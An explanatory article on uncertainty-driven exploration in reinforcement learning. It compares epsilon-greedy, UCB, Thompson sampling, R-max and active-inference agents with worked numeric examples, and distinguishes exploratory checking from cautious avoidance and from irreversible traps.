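# Uncertainty-driven exploration and cautious agents: when checking the whole environment helps and when random exploration does better

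## Exploring, exploiting and the two kinds of uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It usually starts with little knowledge of its environment, and at every step it can either repeat the best action it has found so far or try something else. Uncertainty-driven exploration is a family of methods for making that choice, in which the agent keeps a record of what it has and has not learned and uses it to decide where to explore. The main alternative, which is simpler and takes less computation, is for the agent to mostly do what has worked before and occasionally take a random action. Uncertainty-driven agents tend to check the unfamiliar parts of an environment before they settle on a course of action. Whether this checking is worth the effort depends heavily on how the environment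 is laid out.

Suppose a robot brings tea on request. The robot is the *agent* and the kitchen is its *environment*. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, what it holds and which doors are open. An *action* is anything the robot can do in that state, such as opening a cupboard. A *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action, here 1 when the tea reaches the table and 0 otherwise. One request, from order to delivery, is an *episode*. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, either by choosing one directly or by giving each action a probability. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process (MDP), the field's standard mathematical model.

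The agent's aim is a high total of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the *return* from a given moment is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the size of the effect with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the robot has a mild reason to take the shorter route. Using this discount factor is equivalent to assuming a 1 percent chance that the interaction ends at each step. The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A learning agent has only estimates of these quantities, and its estimates for actions it has rarely taken can be badly wrong.

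Suppose the kitchen now has three cupboards and the family is careless about where it puts the cups. The robot has found a cup in the left cupboard on 70 of 100 tries, in the middle one on 50 of 100, and in the right one on 2 of only 4. It exploits when it opens the left cupboard and explores when it opens one of the others. Exploring the right one is most useful, because it might turn out to be the best of the three. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* defines exploration as taking suboptimal actions to gather the information an agent needs to act well later. An agent needs both behaviors, because one that always exploits never finds out that an action with a poor current estimate is really the better one, and one that always acts at random never uses what it has found.

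Researchers measure how well an agent balances exploring and exploiting in two main ways. The first is *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally from the start. If the best policy earns 0.9 per request on average, and the robot earns 0.6 per request over its first 100 requests, its regret is 30. An agent that keeps taking random actions at a fixed rate keeps losing reward, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Good algorithms' regret grows more slowly. For a finite MDP with H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T total steps, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as √(HSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

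*Sample complexity* measures how much experience an agent needs before its behaviour is close to optimal with high probability, rather than how much reward it loses. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) sets out the usual standard, under which an algorithm is efficient if its sample complexity grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/(1 − γ), and the reciprocals of the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. The two measures can rank agents differently. A robot that spends its first week testing every cupboard may need less experience overall but lose more reward than one that learns slowly while serving tea.

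### What more data can and cannot remove

"Uncertainty" covers two different things, and a pair of coins separates them. One coin is fair, and the observer knows it. Somebody has loaded the other, and the observer has no idea in which direction or how heavily. Before any toss, the sensible forecast for both coins is the same: heads with probability one half. The reasons differ, though, and a standard identity shows how. Write p for the chance of heads, and score a toss as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then

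variance of the next toss = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

where E is the average over the observer's beliefs about p. The term E[p(1 − p)] is *aleatoric* uncertainty, randomness in the coin itself, which no amount of data removes. The term Var(p) is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. For the fair coin the sum is 1/4 + 0. For the loaded coin, if every value of p is equally likely at the outset, it is 1/6 + 1/12. Both add up to 1/4. After 100 tosses of the loaded coin with 80 heads, the epistemic part has fallen to about 0.0016, roughly 1 percent of what remains. A thousand tosses of the fair coin would have taught the observer nothing.

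The cupboards have the same structure. The robot's estimate is 50 percent for both the middle and the right cupboard, but if it began with no opinion, the estimate is now good to within about 5 percentage points for the middle one and only about 19 for the right one. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) argue in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that a region with high epistemic uncertainty is promising to explore, because a visit there can improve the agent's picture of the environment. High aleatoric uncertainty probably makes a region a poor place to explore, since it may hold only a noisy sensor, or something dangerously unpredictable.

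### Directed and undirected exploration

In principle, an agent can settle the trade-off exactly by treating its own beliefs as part of the state and planning over how they will change. But the calculation quickly becomes too large. Three cupboards and up to 100 openings already give about 1.7 billion possible records of hits and misses, and Murphy notes that the calculation is intractable for a full MDP, so practical agents use simple rules instead.

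Thrun (1992), in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, divided these rules into *undirected* and *directed* ones, a division that is still used. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that undirected methods rely on randomness and use no knowledge specific to exploration, whereas directed methods use what the agent has recorded about its own learning to decide what to try next.

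The best-known undirected rule is *epsilon-greedy*. With k actions available, the agent chooses

P(a) = 1 − ε + ε/k for the best-known action, and ε/k for each of the others.

Designers often start with a large ε and lower it as training goes on. One weakness is that a nearly-best action and a hopeless one get the same small share. *Softmax* action choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, repairs that by making the probability depend on the estimated value:

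P(a) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Here ∝ means "in proportion to", and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At τ = 1, an action whose estimate is lower by 2 is chosen about 14 percent as often as its rival. Maximising expected value plus τ times the entropy of the action choice (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) gives the same formula, which is why many deep-learning agents explore using an "entropy bonus". Softmax uses reward estimates, so it is less blind than epsilon-greedy, but Amin and colleagues still class it as undirected. The main reason, given in the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*, is that neither rule distinguishes an action the agent has tried many times from one it has hardly tried.

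Directed rules put that distinction into the formula. An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule is a form of optimism, valuing each option at the top of its plausible range. The agent picks the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + c√(ln t / n(s, a))

where n(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s, t is the number of steps so far, and c sets the strength of the optimism. *Thompson sampling* works from beliefs about the unknown parameters θ of the environment. The agent draws one plausible version and acts as if it were true:

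draw θ from p(θ | history), then take the action that maximises Q(s, a; θ)

There is chance in this rule too, but the spread of the agent's beliefs governs it, and the variety in its choices dies away as the beliefs sharpen. Finally, a *count-based bonus* leaves the choice rule alone and changes the reward:

r(s, a) + β/√n(s, a)

with β setting the size of the bonus. Since the bonus enters as reward, it also feeds into the value function, and a rarely visited place can then attract the agent from many steps away.

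With ε = 0.1, τ = 0.1, c = 1 and β = 1, the rules give the following results for the three cupboards.

| Rule | Left (70 of 100) | Middle (50 of 100) | Right (2 of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, probability of choice | 93% | 3% | 3% |
| Softmax, probability of choice | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| UCB, score (highest wins) | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.65 |
| Thompson sampling, probability of choice | about 83% | about 0.1% | about 17% |
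| Count-based bonus, estimate plus bonus (highest wins) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Epsilon-greedy and softmax treat the middle and right cupboards identically, because their estimates are identical. The other three rules favour the right cupboard over the middle one, some much more strongly than others. If the right cupboard goes on yielding a cup half the time, the UCB rule sends the robot back to it 25 more times before the left one regains the higher score, and the count-based bonus sends it back 8 more times. These numbers depend on c and β, which someone has to choose.

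In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller made an early case against random exploration. They argued that random actions waste an agent's time in regions it already knows well and do needless harm where mistakes matter. They compared three simulated robots in a room with one obstacle and two equally good paths around it. The robot that moved at random crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and the controller it learned found neither path. A robot that exploited almost from the start crashed 11,000 times in 15,000 runs and found one path. The third robot steered towards places where a second network predicted that its model of the room would be inaccurate. It crashed 4,000 times in 15,000 runs and found both paths.

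The experiment was small, and directed exploration alone may not explain the drop in crashes, because the directed robot also had a mechanism that could switch exploration off when it predicted a collision. Thrun and Moller conceded that their method tries to cover more or less the whole space of states and actions, which is hopeless when that space is very large.

### Measuring unfamiliarity in neural networks

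Counting visits works in a kitchen with three cupboards. It fails when the state is a camera image, because the agent almost never sees the same image twice and nearly every count stays at zero or one. Agents built on neural networks need a measure that carries over from one state to similar ones, and two are widely used.

An *ensemble* is a set of networks that learn the same prediction task separately, each from its own random starting weights. The agent uses the variance of their predictions as its measure of epistemic uncertainty. The predictions can differ where data are missing, but they converge where data are plentiful, even if the outcome is noisy, because each network learns the outcome's average.

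*Random network distillation* (RND) uses one network with fixed random weights and trains a second to reproduce its outputs on the states the agent visits. The squared error between their outputs is small for states like those in training and large elsewhere, so it can be used as an exploration bonus.

Counts and RND errors measure *novelty*, or how little the agent has seen of a state. Novelty is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the agent has left to learn there. The two often go together, but a robot that has opened fifty identical cupboard doors can predict how the fifty-first will swing, even though its count for that door is zero. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed an environment in which, over a long enough run, a count-based bonus gives more reward for watching a display whose random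 behaviour the agent already understands than for an inspection that would answer an open question.

Papers differ on how far RND falls short as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration bonuses, classes it as a novelty signal and reserves the phrase "epistemic uncertainty" for ensemble disagreement. But Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that for infinitely wide networks of matching design, the expected RND error equals the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. This gives RND stronger theoretical support than its simplicity suggests, but real networks have finite width, and the variance of an ordinary ensemble is not the uncertainty that Bayes' rule would give. To match that uncertainty, Zanger and colleagues had to replace RND's random target with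 a specially constructed one.

The difference between novelty and epistemic uncertainty matters because many experiments described as being about uncertainty test only a count-based or RND bonus. Whether an agent with one of these bonuses beats epsilon-greedy or loses to it, the result is evidence about seeking novelty. It is evidence about epistemic uncertainty only to the extent that the unfamiliar places in that environment were also the ones where the agent had something left to learn.

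## Why acting on uncertainty leads to checking before exploiting

An uncertainty-driven rule leads an agent to check its surroundings before it settles on a course of action, even if nobody programs it to check. When the agent has hardly tried an option, the range of plausible values for that option is wide. An optimistic rule scores each option near the top of its range, so it favours options with wide ranges. An option's range narrows only when the agent tries it. The agent therefore keeps trying unfamiliar options until the top of every other option's range has dropped below the value of the best option it knows, and then it exploits that best option.

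### Ten unopened doors

Suppose an agent faces eleven doors and can open one at each step. It knows for certain that one of them pays 0.6. It has never opened the other ten, and each of those in fact pays 0.2. The agent scores the ten unfamiliar doors with a simple optimistic rule:

score = average payment so far + 1/√n

where n is the number of times it has opened the door. At n = 0 the score is infinite, so the agent starts by opening each of the ten doors once. Each then scores 1.20, twice as much as the good door, and the score falls slowly from there. After four tries a bad door still scores 0.70, and after six it scores 0.61. The seventh try brings it down to 0.58, and the agent never opens that door again.

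The agent tries each of the ten bad doors seven times before it starts exploiting the good door, because some bad door always has a higher score during those 70 steps. Each try forgoes 0.4 units of reward, so the agent gives up 28 units in total.

An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks a random door one step in ten. Over the same 70 steps, it opens bad doors about six times and loses only about 2.5 units of reward. But it tries any given door only once in 110 steps on average, so after 70 steps it has probably never opened about half of them. It could easily have missed a door with a reward of 0.9. Whether finding such a door is worth losing 28 units depends on how likely it is to exist and how long the agent will be there to use it.

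The agent also checks a door for longer when its reward is close to the best door's. If the gap is Δ, the agent needs roughly 1/Δ² tries before it drops the door. It drops a door that gives no reward after 3 tries, losing 1.8 units of reward compared with choosing the best door. It needs about 100 tries to drop a door that gives 0.5, and loses about 10 units. Each try of the 0.5 door loses less, but the agent tries it so many more times that the total loss is larger.

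The agent stops checking long before it knows how much reward the bad doors give. After seven tries of each, its margin of error is still 0.38 either way. It has established only that each bad door is unlikely to beat 0.6, but that is all it needs to know to make its choice. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) lists "cessation when satisfied" among the properties of human curiosity that would benefit machines, and this rule has a version of it. The UCB rule has a weaker version. Its bonus contains the logarithm of the total number of steps, so the score of a neglected door slowly rises again, and the agent returns to it at longer and longer intervals.

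### What the argument needs

The agent's uncertainty has to be large wherever it has no data. In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) set this uncertainty by hand. If rewards lie between −r and r, they give the reward of any untried action a variance of r², the largest possible for that range. In a small environment, this kind of estimate can guarantee that the agent tries every action in every state. In a large one, where the agent has to generalise from visited states to similar ones, how much it checks depends on what it treats as similar. If the agent in the corridor treated the ten doors as identical and pooled its tries, seven openings would be enough for it to reach a conclusion about all ten, at a total loss of 2.8 units.

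The rule also has to count uncertainty in an option's favour. Being aware of it is not enough. An agent that simply took the best average would open the 0.6 door for ever, however little it knew about the others, and one that subtracted the margin would avoid them even more firmly. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, gets the right sign from a theory of risk. He gives the agent a utility function under which a possible gain outweighs an equal possible loss. If its beliefs about an option follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the option is then worth

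μ + σ²/(2τ)

to the agent, where a smaller τ means a stronger taste for the unknown. With σ² = 1/n and τ = 0.5, a bad door's score falls below 0.6 after 3 tries instead of 7. So two rules can both be optimistic and still differ by more than half in how much they check.

O'Donoghue's agent then applies the softmax formula to these scores. The added uncertainty term makes softmax a directed rule. The algorithm adjusts τ as it learns to keep a bound on regret low.

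Trying an option must also narrow the range of values it might have. Oren and colleagues state explicitly that choosing the highest upper bound guarantees exploration only as long as the bound tightens with more samples. If the agent mistakes aleatoric randomness for ignorance, the range for a noisy door stays wide and the agent never stops checking. There must also be no easier way to learn what the options are worth. An agent that could read a price list on the wall would not need to open the doors.

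### R-max and the imaginary paradise

The corridor is unusually simple because every door is one step away. In most environments the agent has to walk through familiar places to reach an unfamiliar one. The best-known algorithm for that case is R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced and proved to learn efficiently.

An R-max agent keeps a model of its environment with an entry for each action in each state. Every entry starts as "unknown", with a deliberately false description in which the action gives the highest possible reward, R_max, and leads to an imaginary state where everything gives R_max forever. The agent computes the best T-step plan in this model and follows it. Once it has taken an action in a state often enough, it marks the entry "known", replaces the false description with the frequencies it has observed, and makes a new plan.

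The algorithm has no separate exploration step. The agent always does what looks best in its model, and the model looks best where the agent knows least. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that this is enough. For any margin α, in each run of T steps at least one of two things is true:

- the agent's average reward is within α of the best it could achieve over that horizon, or
- it has a probability of at least α/R_max of trying an unknown entry.

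The proof is short if the known entries are exactly right. The plan's value in the model is at least as high as the true optimum, because the model's errors only add reward. The model and the real environment give different rewards only on paths that reach an unknown entry, and the difference in average reward is at most R_max. So if the agent is unlikely to reach an unknown entry, its real reward must be close to the plan's value in the model, and therefore to the optimum. With R_max = 1 and α = 0.05, an agent whose average reward is more than 0.05 below the optimum has at least a 5 percent chance of reaching an unknown entry. Exploration must eventually end because there are finitely many entries and each becomes known after a fixed number of visits.

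That fixed number can be impractically large. For ten states, a horizon of ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula requires about 64 billion visits to each entry. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that algorithms with guarantees of this kind often explore too much and earn little for a long time. Researchers who ran experiments with them tended to tune the parameters, so the guarantee no longer applied. Later theory has greatly reduced the requirements, and *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) proves that a Bayesian algorithm guided by epistemic uncertainty has nearly the best possible worst-case regret.

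Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, analyse a version of R-max in which an action becomes known after a chosen number of tries, m. Until then the agent ignores the action's results and values it at the maximum, so a state looks as good as possible until the agent has tried every action there m times. The rule in the ten-door example is less blunt because it takes disappointing results into account immediately. With m = 20, the R-max agent would open each bad door 20 times, whatever reward it gave, and would forgo 80 units.

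Prior knowledge can reduce how much an agent loses by exploring. Strehl and colleagues let the designer supply an upper limit on what each action could be worth. Their bound on R-max's learning time then counts only actions whose limit is at least about as high as the value of acting optimally from the same state. In the corridor, an agent that knew in advance that six of the ten doors could not yield more than 0.5 would never open those six, and it would forgo 11.2 units instead of 28.

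R-max also requires the agent to recognise which state it is in and to know the maximum reward, although Brafman and Tennenholtz believed the second requirement could be dropped. They also say that their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other. An agent without prior knowledge can discover that an action is good only by trying the alternatives. If one of those leads somewhere bad with no way back, the agent learns which action was good too late to use it.

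### Uncertainty that lies several steps away

R-max carries the appeal of unknown places back to the agent by planning in a false model. Another approach is to leave the model honest and pass the uncertainty itself back. It borrows the *Bellman equation*, the standard way to compute long-term value, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the average value of what comes next. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, showed that a similar equation works for variance:

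u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + the average of u(s′, a′) over the next state s′ and next action a′

Here ν (nu) is the local uncertainty, which is how unsure the agent is about the reward and the next state for this one action. The result, u, is never smaller than the true variance of the agent's beliefs about Q(s, a) if rewards have known limits and the agent cannot return to a state within an episode.

Suppose a robot is at a junction. The left passage leads to a familiar door, and the right one leads through three empty rooms to a door the robot has never opened. The robot has visited the junction and all three rooms thousands of times, so their local uncertainty is close to zero, and a rule based only on local uncertainty would give it no reason to turn right. The equation adds the door's uncertainty to the last room, then to the room before it, and so on back to the junction, so turning right has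 a large u. If the floor were slippery and the robot reached the door only half the time, about half the variance would be passed back to the junction.

The equation averages over the actions the robot's current policy would take. If that policy turns back in the second room, the door's uncertainty never reaches the junction. Oren and colleagues avoid this by passing back the largest u among the next actions instead of the average, which covers any policy the agent might adopt. They also pass uncertainty back through *Monte Carlo tree search*, the planning method that the game-playing program AlphaZero uses to explore many possible futures in a model before it acts.

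The uncertainty equation passes back variance, whereas most bonus-based algorithms give each state a bonus proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and add up the bonuses along the route. This can overstate the uncertainty of long routes. In an example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, one action leads to a single uncertain reward, and the other leads along a chain of H states, each with an uncertain reward that has 1/H of the variance. After n tries of each, the agent is equally unsure about the two totals. But the bonuses along the chain add up to √H times the bonus for the single reward, so the agent has to take the long route H times as often before the two routes have equal bonuses. In a simulation with H = 10 where the short route was better, the agent using the uncertainty equation found this out quickly, while the agent with per-state bonuses took much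 longer and had much higher regret. Some of the checking that uncertainty-driven agents do is therefore an artefact of how they add up their bonuses.

The uncertainty equation also overestimates uncertainty, though by less. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) attributes the excess to randomness in the environment, which the original equation does not separate out, and derives a version that converges to the epistemic uncertainty alone. According to *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), the excess disappears only when the agent has nothing left to learn, or when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. An agent that uses the original equation in a noisy environment therefore checks somewhat more than its ignorance justifies.

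*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) calls behaviour like the robot's right turn *deep exploration*. An agent explores deeply if it considers both what an action will teach it immediately and how the action will position it to learn later. It may accept several losses in a row to reach a place where it expects to learn something.

They contrast this with "myopic" exploration, in which the agent takes an action only if it expects either a good reward or immediate information. Suppose that entering each of the three empty rooms uses a little of the robot's energy. A myopic robot never gets to the door, because entering the first room would use energy and teach it nothing new. This happens even if its estimates of uncertainty are perfect, since it does not use them to plan ahead. On a test grid with N rows that Osband and colleagues designed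 to expose this weakness, an optimistic agent learns the best policy within N episodes, while a myopic one is unlikely ever to learn it.

To explore deeply, an agent using Thompson sampling must also keep the same draw for the whole episode. Osband and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm made a new draw at every step and so did not explore deeply. Suppose the robot has four decisions to make on the way to the door, needs a favourable draw to keep going, and gets one half the time. It arrives half the time if it draws once, but only one time in sixteen if it makes a new draw at each decision. The rule that O'Donoghue and colleagues built on their uncertainty equation also draws a new random number at each step, so passing uncertainty back can lead the robot to set out for the door without ensuring that it keeps going.

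### How much each rule checks

Thompson sampling checks an option in proportion to the chance that it is the best one. In the ten-door example, suppose the agent's belief about each unfamiliar door is a normal distribution around 0.2, with a standard deviation of half the bonus, 1/(2√n). The agent opens one of these ten doors on about 91 percent of steps after trying each once, 58 percent after three tries of each, and 16 percent after seven. Checking and exploiting overlap, because the agent sometimes opens the good door from early on and still occasionally opens a bad one after the optimistic agent has stopped.

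An optimistic agent checks any option whose range of plausible values reaches high enough to be the best, however slim the chance, so it tends to do its checking in one stretch. In environments with many steps, it can also check far more than Thompson sampling does, because it assumes the best about every uncertain state at once. Each assumption may be reasonable, but O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that together they can give a wildly optimistic picture of the environment. A single draw in Thompson sampling is usually high for some states and low for others.

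An agent that seeks only information checks everything it can reach. It doesn't consider reward, so a low reward wouldn't stop it from opening a door again. It would keep opening the ten doors after the optimistic agent had stopped, until another try gave it almost no new information. It would also ignore the door with a reward of 0.6, because it already knows what that door gives.

### Agents that survey the rooms first

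Agents of this last kind exist, and the clearest examples come from *active inference*, a theory of how brains perceive and act that some researchers use to control artificial agents. An active-inference agent compares possible plans by their *expected free energy* and prefers the plan with the lowest:

expected free energy = −(expected information gain) − (expected log-probability of the observations it prefers)

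The second term plays the role of reward. If the designer gives the agent no preferences, only the information gain is left.

de Tinguy, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2024), in *Exploring and Learning Structure*, did exactly that. Their agent moved through simulated buildings of connected rooms, some laid out as squares and others as a ring or a T, and it could see only the floor colour of the room it was in. Whenever it found a way out of a room, it added the room beyond to its map, with a known position and an unknown colour. Those blank rooms promised the most information, so it went to them. It visited all the rooms in close to the smallest possible number of steps, which the researchers took from a planner that had the full map. In the T-shaped building it went to the end of the right arm and then preferred the unvisited left arm to the places it had already seen. Only on the way back to its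 starting point did it show an interest in the walls, to confirm that they were solid. A rival agent that had no way to represent unvisited rooms kept returning to ones it knew and took far more steps.

A second study, *Spatial and Temporal Hierarchy for Autonomous Navigation using Active Inference* (de Tinguy, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024), used camera-like images and larger mazes of 9 to 20 rooms. A run succeeded if the agent saw at least 90 percent of the maze. Depending on maze size, the active-inference agent succeeded in 81 to 94 percent of runs, and C-BET, a reinforcement-learning method that also plans and estimates uncertainty, in 74 to 87 percent. An agent with a curiosity bonus succeeded in 16 to 32 percent, one with an RND bonus in 7 to 26 percent, and one with a count-based bonus in at most 13 percent. All five agents had some incentive to seek out the unfamiliar, but the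 three with bonuses usually failed, probably because the mazes were new to them. The active-inference agent built a map as it went and used it to plan, whereas a bonus can draw an agent towards a distant room only if the agent's value estimates already cover that room.

These surveys are weaker evidence about checking before exploiting than they look, because the agents had nothing to exploit. *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025), a study of robot navigation, observes that earlier work has tended to treat exploring and goal-seeking separately. The larger maze study did also test goal-seeking. In 89 percent of runs, the agent found a white tile in a maze it had never seen. In another test, De Tinguy and colleagues let the agent explore the maze first, then moved it back to the start and had it find the tile. In the smallest mazes, 80 percent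 of the successful runs took less than three times as many steps as the ideal route, not counting the survey. Over all the mazes, however, the success rate fell to 76 percent. The map from the survey contained mistakes, and the agent relied on them. It headed for a wrong target in about 35 percent of runs, compared with 29 percent when it started without a map.

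## What "cautious" means here, and what it does not

People use "cautious" for at least three habits, and an agent can have one without the others. Suppose a robot reaches a door it has never opened. It is *checking* if it opens the door and looks before deciding where to work. It is *avoiding the unfamiliar* if it leaves the door shut because it does not know what is behind it. It is *avoiding harm* if it keeps away from things that could damage it or hurt someone. Familiarity matters much less to avoiding harm, since a robot with this habit keeps away from a hot stove even if it has seen the stove many times.

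Checking and avoiding the unfamiliar are opposite responses to the same uncertainty. Write μ for an option's estimated value and σ for the epistemic uncertainty in that estimate. Many rules of both types amount to scoring the option as

μ + kσ

and they differ in the sign of k. Suppose a familiar option is worth 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.3. With k = 1 the unfamiliar option scores 0.7 and the agent tries it. With k = −1 it scores 0.1 and the agent leaves it alone. Harm does not appear in the formula. It depends on how bad the outcomes can get and whether the agent can recover from them, and an agent may be quite certain about both.

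Uncertainty-driven exploration makes k positive, which is why it leads to checking. Ma and Lee's algorithm goes further than adding a bonus for uncertainty. The more uncertain the agent is about an action, the more that uncertainty replaces the action's estimated reward. Rules like these send the agent toward the unfamiliar. They can also lead it into harm, because the places it knows least about include any dangers it has not yet met.

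Much of the literature, however, uses "cautious" to mean avoidance, so a "cautious agent" in one paper may do the opposite of what a careful explorer does in another.

### Caution as avoidance

The usage is old in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system towards a target. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a very small example. A system has position x and should be at zero. At each step the controller applies a push u, and the next position is ax + bu plus some random noise. The controller does not know b, which is how strongly the system responds to a push. Its belief about b has mean μ and variance σ². If U is the cost of pushing, the push with the lowest expected cost over the next step is

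u = −aμx/(U + μ² + σ²)

Control theorists call this "cautious" control, because the σ² in the denominator makes the push weaker as uncertainty grows. If a, μ, x and U are all 1, a controller with no uncertainty about b pushes with strength 0.5. At σ² = 98 it pushes with strength 0.01, which reveals almost nothing about b. With noise of variance 1, that push reduces the controller's uncertainty only from 98 to about 97, whereas a push of 0.5 would have reduced it to about 4. Because the uncertainty stays high, the controller keeps pushing weakly. In extreme cases it never acts or learns, even far from its target. This is called the "turn-off phenomenon", a name Klenske and Hennig trace to work from 1967.

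*D-World* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes turn-off as the opposite of *probing*, control theorists' term for acting in order to learn. Probing makes sense once the controller plans at least two steps ahead, because a stronger push now helps it choose the next one better. In Klenske and Hennig's two-step version of the example, the best first push is slightly above or below zero, even though zero looks safest.

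*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) defines caution as aversion to the risk that comes from epistemic uncertainty. The first test uses pictures of handwritten digits. Ten of the agent's actions each name a digit and give a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An eleventh action, which the researchers think of as asking for help, always gives a reward of 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters and gets no further feedback.

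The method gets avoidance from an ensemble in three steps:

- The networks in the ensemble learn to predict the reward of each action from the digit pictures.
- For a new picture, the algorithm repeatedly draws N of these networks and keeps the k that give the lowest rewards.
- It adjusts the policy to do well against the average of those k, and repeats.

Suppose half the networks predict a reward of 1 for calling a boot an "8", half predict 0, and all of them predict about 0.25 for asking for help. The average prediction for "8" is 0.5, so an agent that goes by the average calls the boot an 8. The lowest of 20 predictions for "8" is almost certainly 0, so an agent that plans for the lowest prediction asks for help. On digits, the networks' predictions for the right answer also agree, so the same agent hardly ever asks.

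An agent with a single network asked for help with fewer than 2 percent of the clothing pictures. With k = 1 and N = 20, the cautious agent asked for help with 89 percent of the clothing pictures and 68 percent of the letters, but fewer than 2 percent of familiar digits. The letters it answered tended to look like digits. The high rates for clothing and letters depend on working out the policy for one picture at a time. When the algorithm picked the worst networks for a whole set of pictures at once, the rate fell to 29 percent for clothing and no more than 6 percent for letters.

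Mohammedalamen and colleagues also trained agents to drive a simulated car on a road with obstacles only on the shoulders, then tested them with obstacles in the lanes. Ordinary agents almost always stayed at full speed. The cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some networks in the ensemble had generalised from collisions on the shoulders to collisions in the lanes.

An agent can avoid the unfamiliar only if it has a familiar alternative. The method failed when the networks had seen only 1 percent of the digit pictures, with some noise added to the rewards. The networks had not yet learned that asking for help reliably gave a small reward, so planning for the worst did not make the agent ask more often.

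Avoidance also suited these tests because the agents had finished learning, so examining the boot more closely would have taught them nothing they could use. In an agent that is still learning, avoidance can cause turn-off.

### An unknown room that may hold a trap

Now suppose the unopened door leads either to a room with high reward forever or to one with low reward and no way out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An optimistic agent goes in and an avoidant one stays out, but neither can guarantee a high reward without more information. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

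In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption and studied *asymptotically optimal* agents. In any environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from wherever it has ended up. This requirement is weak, because an agent that falls into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible from inside.

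Even so, an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything. The proof starts with an agent that tries some sequence of actions n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. A second environment is identical except that the next try would bring the maximum reward forever. Because the agent never makes that try, it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. It therefore passes up the maximum reward forever in the second environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The proof relies on the assumption that the agent's actual prospects stay short of the maximum, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". Without this assumption, an agent already getting nearly the highest possible reward could stop exploring and still be asymptotically optimal.

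If a situation keeps recurring in which some sequence of actions has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the agent will try that sequence again and again. After 500 tries, its chance of having survived is less than 1 percent, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunity stops arising. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. So, with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

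The theorem sets no time limit, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time before it falls into a trap. It also applies only to agents that never rule out any computable environment, however far-fetched. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, but he would have had to in order to be asymptotically optimal. The theorem does not cover an agent that already knows some actions are not worth trying. Random exploration by itself does not protect an agent, since an epsilon-greedy agent that never stops exploring will also eventually fall into any trap that is one action away.

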